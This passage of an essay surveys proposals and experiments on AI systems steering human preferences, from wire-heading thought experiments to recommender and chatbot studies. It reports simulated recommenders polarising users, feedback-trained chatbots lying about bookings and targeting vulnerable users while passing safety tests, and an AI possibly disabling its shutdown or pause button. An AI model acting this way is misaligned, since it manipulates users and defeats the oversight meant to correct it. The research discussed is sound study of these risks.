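EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of policy π under preference state θ. Among the policies that pass the test, the AI must choose one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy scores higher under one preference state without scoring lower under another. All the other objectives considered can lead to policies that fail the test, so at least one version of the person might be better off if the AI didn't exist.

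The rule allows some influence. For example, a tutor may change a pupil as long as every version of the pupil, including the one who hasn't had the lessons, rates the whole course at least as highly as no course. But the natural Bob loses 110 points each time the AI shows him a conspiracy theory instead of doing nothing, so he vetoes any policy that ever shows him one, and the AI can only leave him alone. Diana's numbers are the same, so the AI can't nudge her off the couch either.

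This caution becomes a bigger problem as AIs become more capable, because Θ includes every preference state the AI could bring about. If an AI could talk someone into wanting no help from machines, that possible version of the person would veto everything it did. If no action passes the test, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking whether anyone should build the system at all.

With only a few reachable preference states, the rule can be too permissive. Suppose an AI can cure a man's illness, which is worth 1,000 points by any of his standards. It can also give him a craving for brain stimulation and keep him supplied, which his present self scores at −900 and his craving self at +900 (the numbers are invented):

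| Policy | Score from present self | Score from craving self |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Wire-head him | −900 | 900 |
| Cure him | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Cure him and wire-head him | 100 | 1,900 |

Wire-heading alone fails the test, but it passes when the AI combines it with the cure, because both selves prefer the combination to doing nothing. Doing nothing also passes, but it isn't Pareto efficient, because both selves prefer the cure. The present self likes the cure alone best and the craving self likes the combination best, so both are Pareto efficient and the AI may choose either. Designers could rule out the combination by comparing each policy with the cure instead of with doing nothing. But they would then have to decide what the fair comparison is in every other case, and the rule was supposed to avoid that kind of judgement.

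### Counting what people are able to achieve

Another proposed repair is to leave people's actual preferences out of the AI's score. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, design an AI that tries to increase people's ability to pursue many different goals, without knowing or guessing which goals they have. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* had earlier argued that designers should explicitly protect people's long-term agency, because an AI that does what people intend may still erode it.

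Heitzig and Potham treat a goal *g* as an event that a person might want to bring about. V(g) is the probability that the person would succeed if *g* were their goal, given their knowledge, their habits and what other people do. Their power, in bits, is

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

The sum covers every goal the designers count as possible. Setting ζ above 1 makes reliability matter, and the simulation uses ζ = 2. With that value, someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. If the only choice is between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes and none shared between them, the person has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

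Would a person whom an AI had simplified score lower? Heitzig and Potham's equations suggest that it depends on what the AI simplifies. Consider four invented people, each facing a single choice among eight outcomes:

| Person | Power in bits |
| --- | --- |
| Has complex wants and chooses reliably | 3 |
| Has one simple want and chooses just as reliably | 3 |
| Reaches for the stimulator 90% of the time, whatever their goal | 0.1 |
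| Chooses at random, whatever their goal | −3 |

The formula doesn't lower the score of a person with one simple want, because it counts what they could achieve if they wanted something else. It gives a compulsive wire-head almost no credit. Stimulation is certain, but the chance of reaching each of the other seven outcomes is only 0.1, so the sum is 1 + 7 × 0.1² = 1.07. This result depends on the AI's model of the person. If the AI thought they could put the stimulator down at any time, it would credit them with all 3 bits.

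The proposal discourages the AI from giving people compulsions, but it doesn't protect the richness of what they want. Because the AI predicts behaviour by averaging over goals people might have, it can't raise its score by simplifying anyone's wants. But it also has no reason to avoid actions that shrink people's wants as a side effect.

The formula may also give the AI a reason to change people's characters. A man who could never bring himself to leave his elderly father can pursue fewer goals than a man who could. If the AI's model treats this loyalty as a habit that gets in the way of other goals, weakening it would raise his score.

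People can still get what they want from such an AI by asking. Heitzig and Potham expect it to commit to following instructions, because a person with a reliable assistant can achieve more. It would also ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. In one simple model, with a person who makes mistakes 10% of the time, it asks twice and then obeys. It would hand over the means of self-harm only to someone it thought rational and very unlikely to use them, so it might well refuse to give a convinced hedonist a wire-heading electrode.

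The AI's score also limits how far it can trade one person's power for another's. With the settings Heitzig and Potham recommend, no gain to someone who already has at least 1 bit of power can make up for reducing another person from 1 bit to 0. For example, the AI couldn't justify taking away one person's last either-or choice by giving someone else thousands more options.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the AI might give people false beliefs about one another if accurate ones would leave them with less power. They also say it would usually disable a button that destroyed it and keep one that paused it, but might disable the pause button too if it thought itself very helpful. They call for independent testers to look for failures in the whole approach.

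They also ran a small simulation in which a locked door kept a person from a goal that the AI didn't know about. In all five training runs, the AI learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. The result shows that an AI can help someone without knowing what they want. But the AI couldn't change what the person wanted, so the simulation doesn't test whether the design prevents preference steering.

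Designers would still have to decide which goals count as different. If each shade of white paint counts as a separate goal, choosing among 64 shades gives someone 6 bits of power, while choosing whether to marry gives only 1 bit.

### The repairs compared

| Repair | Does it block wire-heading? | Does it permit growth? | What must designers specify? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use the preferences people start with | Yes, unless those preferences favour it or the AI misreads them | No, and the AI may prevent it | Whose preferences count, and from what date |
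| Use the AI's current estimate | It stops the AI tampering with its own scoring, but may not protect people | Only if the estimate allows for it | What the AI is estimating, and what counts as evidence |
| Use the preferences people would have had without the AI | It removes the reward for changing people, but allows side effects | Only growth that would have happened anyway | What doing nothing means, and how people would have changed |
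| Forbid any departure from those preferences | Yes, unless it would have happened anyway | Only growth that would have happened anyway | The same, and how exact the match must be |
| Use idealised preferences | Only if idealised people would reject it | Yes, where idealised people would approve | The idealisation, and whom it starts from |
| Require every preference state to agree | Usually, but the AI may be able to combine it with a large benefit | Only if every reachable preference state accepts it | Which preference states are reachable, and what to compare policies with |
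| Increase what people are able to achieve | Yes, if the AI recognises that a craving limits what people can do | Yes, but the AI is indifferent to what people come to want | Which goals count as different, and how habits limit people |

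## Whether trained systems steer preferences

The repairs all deal with incentives, and an incentive does harm only if a real system acts on it. The last of the five premises is that the AI plans for its score. One objection to this premise is that an intelligent machine would recognise wire-heading as a mistake. Another is that training a machine with rewards doesn't make it want rewards. Experiments on recommenders and chatbots add some evidence, though most of it comes from simulated people.

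The experiments also measure different things. A system can earn higher ratings without changing anyone, by telling people what they like to hear. It can change what people believe, for example by convincing a traveller that his flight is booked. It can change what they want. It can also make their wants simpler, for example by replacing ten cravings with one, which is what most people imagine when they worry about wire-heading. Even when a system changes people, the change may be a side effect of something else that training rewarded.

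### Would an intelligent machine see the mistake?

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore (2014) argues against the idea that a superintelligent AI told to make people happy might put everyone on a dopamine drip. We would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, and Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent. He takes Hibbard's side in the argument about smiley faces.

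Loosemore also argues that any capable machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its probabilities are uncertain and it has to cut its searches short. If the programmers told it that the dopamine plan came from a design error, the scenario would work only if the machine replied that it didn't care. It would then be acting as if its conclusions were infallible while knowing that they weren't. Loosemore thinks that a machine built this way would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. An online version of the essay, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, says only that the redesigned machine would "(probably)" be safer.

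Whether the programmers' protest reveals an error depends on the machine's goal. The call-centre employee who hangs up on every caller may know what his managers wanted, but he is still right about how to rank first. Similarly, a machine that maximises a fixed measure of happiness can accept everything the programmers say about their intentions without finding a mistake in its plan. Loosemore's argument is much stronger for a value learner, which uses evidence such as the protest to learn what people want.

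Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, used to worry that machines wouldn't understand what people want. In her 2024 talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, she gives the example of a robot that is told to clean a room and sweeps away a house of cards because it hasn't learned that anyone cares about it. With a language model, the robot could now infer that someone probably does. Dragan now worries that engineers have no reliable way to make a model's goal match what it has learned about people's wishes. Instead, they train it on human feedback, which may teach it a different goal.

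Dragan thinks asking the model what people want is promising, but the answer may depend on how engineers ask. In a 2024 talk, she described asking a model a question close to the wire-heading problem, which was whether, if improving people's lives were very costly, it would do something that only made them think they were happy. When she asked for an answer and an explanation, the model said no, because the happiness would be fake. When she asked for just a yes or no, it said yes. This single example is weak evidence of how often models contradict themselves.

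Understanding what people want can make a machine with a bad goal more dangerous. Dragan points out that a machine that wrongly believed people wanted its plan would have no reason to hide it, so they would have plenty of chances to correct it. A machine that knew people would object but pursued the plan anyway would do better by deceiving them.

Yudkowsky had suggested giving an AI code that compares its plans with what the programmers intended, but warned that the AI might rewire the programmers' brains to make them approve. Loosemore's best point is to ask why a machine that has to check before acting would rewire anyone before checking. If the rule is "do nothing without approval", he is right, because rewiring a brain is an action that needs approval. But if the designers score the machine on how satisfied the programmers are, rewiring them raises the score, and the rule becomes another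 standard that the machine can change. Even the stricter rule protects people only if they understand what they are approving. One reader of the online version objected that the machine could get permission for something that sounds harmless, and later use it to gain control of the programmers.

Loosemore also blames the scenarios on AI that reasons with explicit logical statements and maximises an explicit utility function. He expects better behaviour from systems that settle on an answer by satisfying many weak constraints at once, as he thinks brains do. He noted that no system of the logical kind had yet reached human-level intelligence, while the roughly seven billion people then alive were examples of the other kind. The neural networks behind chatbots are more like the second kind, so experiments on them partly test his view.

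### Does a reward become a goal?

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that training with rewards does not usually produce a machine that pursues them. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses to get the reward without doing the task rather than do the task without getting the reward. For example, such an agent would choose the reward for eating pizza over eating the pizza.

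Turner starts from the premise that a reward during training strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot gets better at spotting rubbish, picking it up and carrying it to the bin, and these habits come to drive its choices. Later it learns that the button changes its habits. It could press the button itself, but that would only teach it to press the button more, and the rubbish would stay on the floor. A robot that cares about tidying has no reason to do this. Turner thinks people usually avoid wire-heading for a similar reason. Someone who has come to care about dogs, for example, can see that they would stop caring about them if they wire-headed.

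Mathematical proofs show that some learning methods will find the policy with the highest reward, but only under conditions that Turner says no real system meets. For example, an agent that had to try every action at least once would soon destroy itself. The fact that training selects for high reward also doesn't show that the trained system will care about reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and people mostly care about other things.

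Turner's argument is a good objection to the claim that a trained system must be planning for its score, but it doesn't rule out training that rewards steering. A system can steer people without planning to. Suppose a music service tries out different playlists at random, and listeners who get very repetitive ones listen for longer the next month. If training credits those playlists with the extra listening, the service will choose them more often. The system doesn't need to predict the change in taste or want the reward. But training does have to connect the playlist with listening a month later, which a myopic method wouldn't do.

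Turner added a note in 2023 saying the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly in response to reward, without using a model of the world to predict the results of its actions. He makes an exception for AIXI, an idealised agent defined as maximising reward, which he says would kill everyone and wire-head itself forever. He doesn't think any real system is on the way to becoming AIXI. But the music service with the ten-day plan also compares forecasts of its score, so his argument doesn't cover it either.

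*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* argues that systems that never stop learning raise another problem. It imagines a future AI that learns in two ways, roughly as the essay's author thinks brains do. One process improves the AI's picture of the world, and the other adjusts its desires to fit the rewards it gets. If the second process keeps running, the AI's desires will match the reward function more and more closely, including any mistakes in it. An AI rewarded for signs of human happiness might at first care about helping people. But it could get more reward by modifying people to show more of those signs, and continued learning would push it in that direction.

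Engineers could switch off the second process, but the AI would then have to apply its old wants to situations that nobody had trained it for. The AI might also protect its own wants, just as someone might never try a cigarette for fear of getting hooked. Turner relies on this possibility. The essay treats it as a strong tendency in capable systems but not a certainty, and it could also protect bad wants from correction. So the reply to Turner shows that a system that keeps learning could end up pursuing reward despite good intentions early on, but not that it will.

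Dragan thinks the serious risks begin when models can pursue a goal coherently in situations unlike their training. A language model might learn to plan just by predicting what people write, since people plan. Later training would then only need to direct this ability toward a goal that looks good during training. She presents this as one of several possible routes and doesn't claim that it has happened.

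### Russell's prediction about clicks

The best-known claim that machines already steer preferences comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Social media companies often use algorithms that choose posts to maximize clicks. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argues that the way to maximize clicks is to change users so that their clicks are easier to predict, not to show them what they already like. He says the algorithms push users towards political extremes because people with extreme views tend to be more predictable. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

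Such an algorithm benefits from knowing which post someone will click. Predictability alone doesn't help it, because a man who never clicks is perfectly predictable but gives it no clicks. Suppose a woman wants to read about football on half her evenings and about cooking on the rest, and the algorithm can't predict which evening is which. If it can show her only one post each evening, it gets a click half the time. If she lost her interest in cooking and wanted football every evening, it would get a click every time. In this case, the more predictable reader would also be the one with simpler wants.

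But the algorithm has to learn that changing users' tastes can increase clicks. A single post probably has a tiny effect on anyone's tastes, and ordinary variation in clicks could easily hide it. The algorithm might gain far more by better predicting what users already like. It can also get more clicks by showing someone a channel she hadn't heard of, which informs her without necessarily changing what she wants. And extreme posts may attract clicks immediately, in which case an algorithm that ignored users' future tastes would show the same posts, and any radicalisation would be a side effect.

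Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, distinguish recommenders that exploit their influence over users from those whose influence is a side effect. They compare the real recommender with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two make different choices in at least one situation, the real recommender is exploiting its influence. Otherwise, any influence it has is a side effect. Researchers can easily switch off the effects of recommendations in a simulation, but not in real people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes a similar test for whether a system's influence is deliberate, in which researchers change how its actions affect people and see whether it adapts in a way that maintains its influence.

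### A recommender that moved its users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes respond to what they see. Each user's preference and each item is a direction on a circle. Items that point the same way as the user's preference score highest, and items that point the opposite way score negative. Each round, the recommender picks one of six mixes of items and the user chooses an item from it. The user's preference then shifts towards whatever the recommender seems likely to supply, rather as Elster's fox came to want what it could get, though the user's present tastes still have some influence.

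The simulation also gives the recommender a reason to make people predictable. A user's chance of choosing an item is proportional to

(share of that item in the mix) × exp(β × match)

where "match" measures how well the item fits the user's preference. A higher β makes choices more consistent. Suppose a mix contains equal numbers of items with matches of +1 and −1. With β = 1, the user chooses the better kind 88% of the time, for an average score of 0.76. With β = 4, the user almost always chooses it and the average is nearly 1. Carroll and colleagues made β depend on where on the circle a user's preference lies, with peaks of 1 and 4 in two different places.

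They then compared a myopic recommender with one that planned ahead. They scored each by the preferences users had at the time, by the preferences users started with, and by the preferences users would have had if the recommendations had been random:

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
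| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, scored on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but judged by the users' starting preferences, the result was slightly worse than nothing. The planner moved users' preferences far from where they began and into one small region. The formal account of influence incentives predicts this pattern, and training rewarded the change. The myopic recommender moved users' preferences in the same direction, though less far. Its reward did not depend on their later preferences, so that shift was a side effect.

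The recommender in the last row had to do well by all three standards. It kept users much closer to their starting preferences, but engagement was nearly 30% lower than with the ordinary planner. Carroll and colleagues call this reduction slight, though a company that depends on advertising might not.

The users' preferences changed and probably became more predictable, but the users did not end up with fewer wants. Each user's preferences are always a single direction on the circle, so no user could lose an interest in cooking. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a planner would act on its incentive, and that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways. Their result shows that a planner can find this strategy when it is available.

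They also wanted to predict such shifts before a company releases a recommender. They trained a model on 7,500 records of simulated users interacting with older recommenders, then used it to forecast the effects of new ones. It ranked the new recommenders correctly, so an engineer comparing designs would have chosen the right one. But it estimated that the ordinary planner would score 1.28 by users' starting preferences, when the true score was −0.08. An engineer who checked only the planner might therefore have concluded that it did users some good.

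### A recommender that polarised its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simpler simulation about politics. A recommender shows each user 30 articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Articles from the opposing side make left-wing and right-wing users more partisan, which raises their chance of clicking articles from their own side, up to 75%. The recommender has no information about a user's politics at the start, and earns a point for each click.

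The system learned to show left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, apparently to find out their political leaning. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. For the rest of the session it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Opposing articles didn't polarise centrists, and the system just showed them what they liked.

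A rough calculation shows how this could increase clicks. Showing a strong-left user 30 left-wing articles would bring 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average if the click rate stayed at 40%. If the recommender shows 8 right-wing articles first and they bring 0.8 clicks, the other 22 articles must bring more than 11.2 to beat that total, which requires a click rate above 51%. If the right-wing articles raised the rate to 75%, the total would be 0.8 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3.

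Training clearly rewarded this influence. If articles couldn't change users' preferences, a recommender that had identified a user as left-wing would gain nothing by showing articles with a 10% chance of a click for a quarter of the session. The strategy also worked on types of user that weren't included in training.

Yet a much cruder policy earned about as many clicks. It recommended articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, since training kept arriving at the manipulative policy even though a similarly rewarding and less harmful one existed. It also means that a company might give up very little by choosing the safer policy. (The crude policy does some polarising of its own, because a third of its early articles come from the other side, but only by chance.)

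Turner's objection has little force against this recommender. The recommender used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a basic version because it provably converges on the best policy, so their experiment meets the conditions that Turner says real systems don't. Large companies would use versions built on neural networks, which aren't guaranteed to do so. The simulation shows that the best policy was manipulative, but not that a commercial system would find it.

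The change here was in the users' chance of clicking on each source. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably, so the result could be a change in what users want or in what they think is true. No one's politics became simpler, either. A strong-left user kept the same favourite source and clicked on it more often.

### Recommenders and real people

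Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarising effect in their simulation on research by Christopher Bail and others, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. Carroll and colleagues cite other studies in which changing what people saw affected their behaviour, moods, beliefs or preferences. So recommenders seem to have some influence over people. But a study in which researchers choose what people see can't show that a recommender would learn to use that influence.

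Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun using reinforcement learning in its recommender, and Carroll and colleagues mention work at YouTube and Meta that significantly improved performance. In the terms used here, better performance means higher ratings. The higher ratings could come from steering users, but could just as well come from learning sooner what users already like.

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted preference steering happens in practice. One reason is that researchers have limited access to recommenders. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* observes that outside researchers usually need a company's permission to study its recommender, and that companies seldom give it when the findings could embarrass them. Asking users doesn't solve the problem, because they may not know how a recommender has influenced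 them, and the question itself may prompt them to say that it has.

A convincing field experiment would randomly assign people to a myopic recommender or one that plans ahead. After some months, it would remove both and let everyone choose from the same full catalogue. If the two groups chose differently, the recommenders had changed more than what people were offered. The researchers would still need to show that this difference increased the planner's reward, since the myopic recommender in the simulation also shifted people's preferences without being rewarded for it. The experiment would not test Russell's claim about fascism, which depends on how elections and political movements work as well as on what people click.

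### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Companies usually train chatbots on the judgements of paid annotators, but ratings from ordinary users are free and plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what might happen if a company trained on those instead. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and gave each answer a thumbs up or thumbs down. The experimenters trained the chatbot on its best-rated and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version. They did this in four kinds of situation, with 128,000 different openings in all:

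| Situation | What the chatbot learned to do | What this changed in the simulated user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style conversations | Encourage harmful wishes that the user already had | Ratings |
| Help with bookings | Claim that a failed booking had worked, or suggest not going | Ratings, and what the user believed about the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Leave out the bad consequences | What the user did, and through that the ratings |
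| Political questions | Agree with the user, however extreme the view | Ratings |

At first the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. Training rewarded all of it, but most of it didn't steer preferences. For example, a user in a therapy-style conversation who wanted to go back to drugs already wanted to before the chatbot replied, and the chatbot got a thumbs up by approving.

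The advice conversations come closest to steering. In one, the simulated user hasn't decided whether to try smoking. If the chatbot persuades the user to try it, the user enjoys it and gives higher ratings for the rest of the conversation. So the chatbot gains by changing the person who rates it, as the music service did with its ambient loops. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic because it assumes the harmful choice turns out to be pleasant. They also measured what users did rather than what they wanted, and someone who tries a cigarette on a chatbot's advice hasn't necessarily acquired a taste for smoking.

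### The two per cent

Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit, so Williams and colleagues also tried a mixed population of users in the therapy-style conversations. Some users rated harmful encouragement highly, and the descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The others came across as independent and rated sound advice more highly. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and give them harmful encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else.

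A simple example shows why so small a minority is enough. Suppose the 2% of users who are vulnerable give +1 for encouragement and −1 for sound advice, and everyone else does the opposite. A chatbot that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and one that encourages everyone averages −0.96. One that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the response it prefers averages 1. That is only 0.04 more than giving everyone sound advice, but the other 98% of users score the chatbot just as highly, so nothing in training discourages this behavior.

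This also makes the behaviour hard to catch. If a tester tried the chatbot with 50 randomly chosen users, there would be a 36% chance that none of them was vulnerable. Williams and colleagues also found that their manipulative chatbots often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

Mixing ordinary safety training into the process barely reduced the harm, but it improved the chatbot's results on safety tests, which could give a company false confidence. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led the chatbot to manipulate people in subtler ways.

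The experiment is evidence against Loosemore's hope that a system with many weak constraints would be safe. The chatbot had many constraints from its earlier training, but a few rounds of thumbs up overrode them. Its behaviour followed the reward closely, but that doesn't show that it wanted the reward. When Williams and colleagues let it write out its reasoning in private, they found some passages that looked like deliberate strategy. More often, it produced strained justifications for whatever training had rewarded. This fits Turner's view that reward builds habits, though the habits in this case were harmful.

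These results all come from simulated users whose vulnerability the experimenters designed, including some who were dependent on the chatbot from the start. The results suggest that a chatbot might exploit people who already depend on it, but not that it would make anyone dependent.

### Flattery outside the simulation

There is better evidence from real people that training on human judgement can raise ratings without improving anything else. Williams and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs, with some evidence that training on human feedback contributes to this. Dragan describes an experiment on tasks where the researchers knew the right way to score the answers. After the model was trained on human feedback, people rated its answers more highly, but its real performance was worse. The evaluators had come to believe something false about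 the answers, and training had rewarded the model for it. Nothing in her account suggests that their preferences changed.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it was too flattering. The withdrawal shows that a company can release a model that pleases people in a way the company later regrets, but it doesn't show how the model affected its users. Some may have become more confident in bad ideas, which would be a change in belief. Others may have come to prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, which would be a change in preference that made them easier to please. To tell these effects apart, researchers would have to measure users' beliefs and preferences before and after they used the update, then compare the changes with those in a similar group that used a less flattering version.

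### Whether anyone's wants became simpler

Russell's claim implies that people's preferences would become simpler, at least for the woman who gave up cooking, but none of these experiments measures that. In the circle simulation, users' preferences changed, but the users did not want fewer things. In the political simulation, users came to like a source even more than they already did. The chatbot experiments recorded what simulated users did and how they rated the answers, so they would not have detected simpler preferences.

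Researchers could look for signs that a music service steers its listeners' preferences by measuring the variety in what they play. A listener who divides her time evenly among eight kinds of music has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of variety in her choices, and one who plays only ambient loops has none. Researchers would have to measure this when she could play anything she liked, because the figure would also fall to zero if the service stopped offering the other seven kinds. Even then, a lower figure would show only that her choices had narrowed. A taste for ambient loops would make her easier to satisfy, but a new love of one difficult composer would lower the figure just as much without doing so.
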